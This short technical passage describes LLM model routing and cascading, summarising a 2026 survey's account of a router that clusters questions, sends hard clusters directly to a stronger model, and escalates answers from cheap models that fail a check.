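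A system can also use forecasts only to skip the cheap model when it is very likely to fail. According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), the router in *Cluster, Route, Escalate* sorts questions into groups and sends the groups that cheap models handle badly straight to a stronger model. Cheap models attempt the rest, and questions whose answers fail a check then go to a stronger model.
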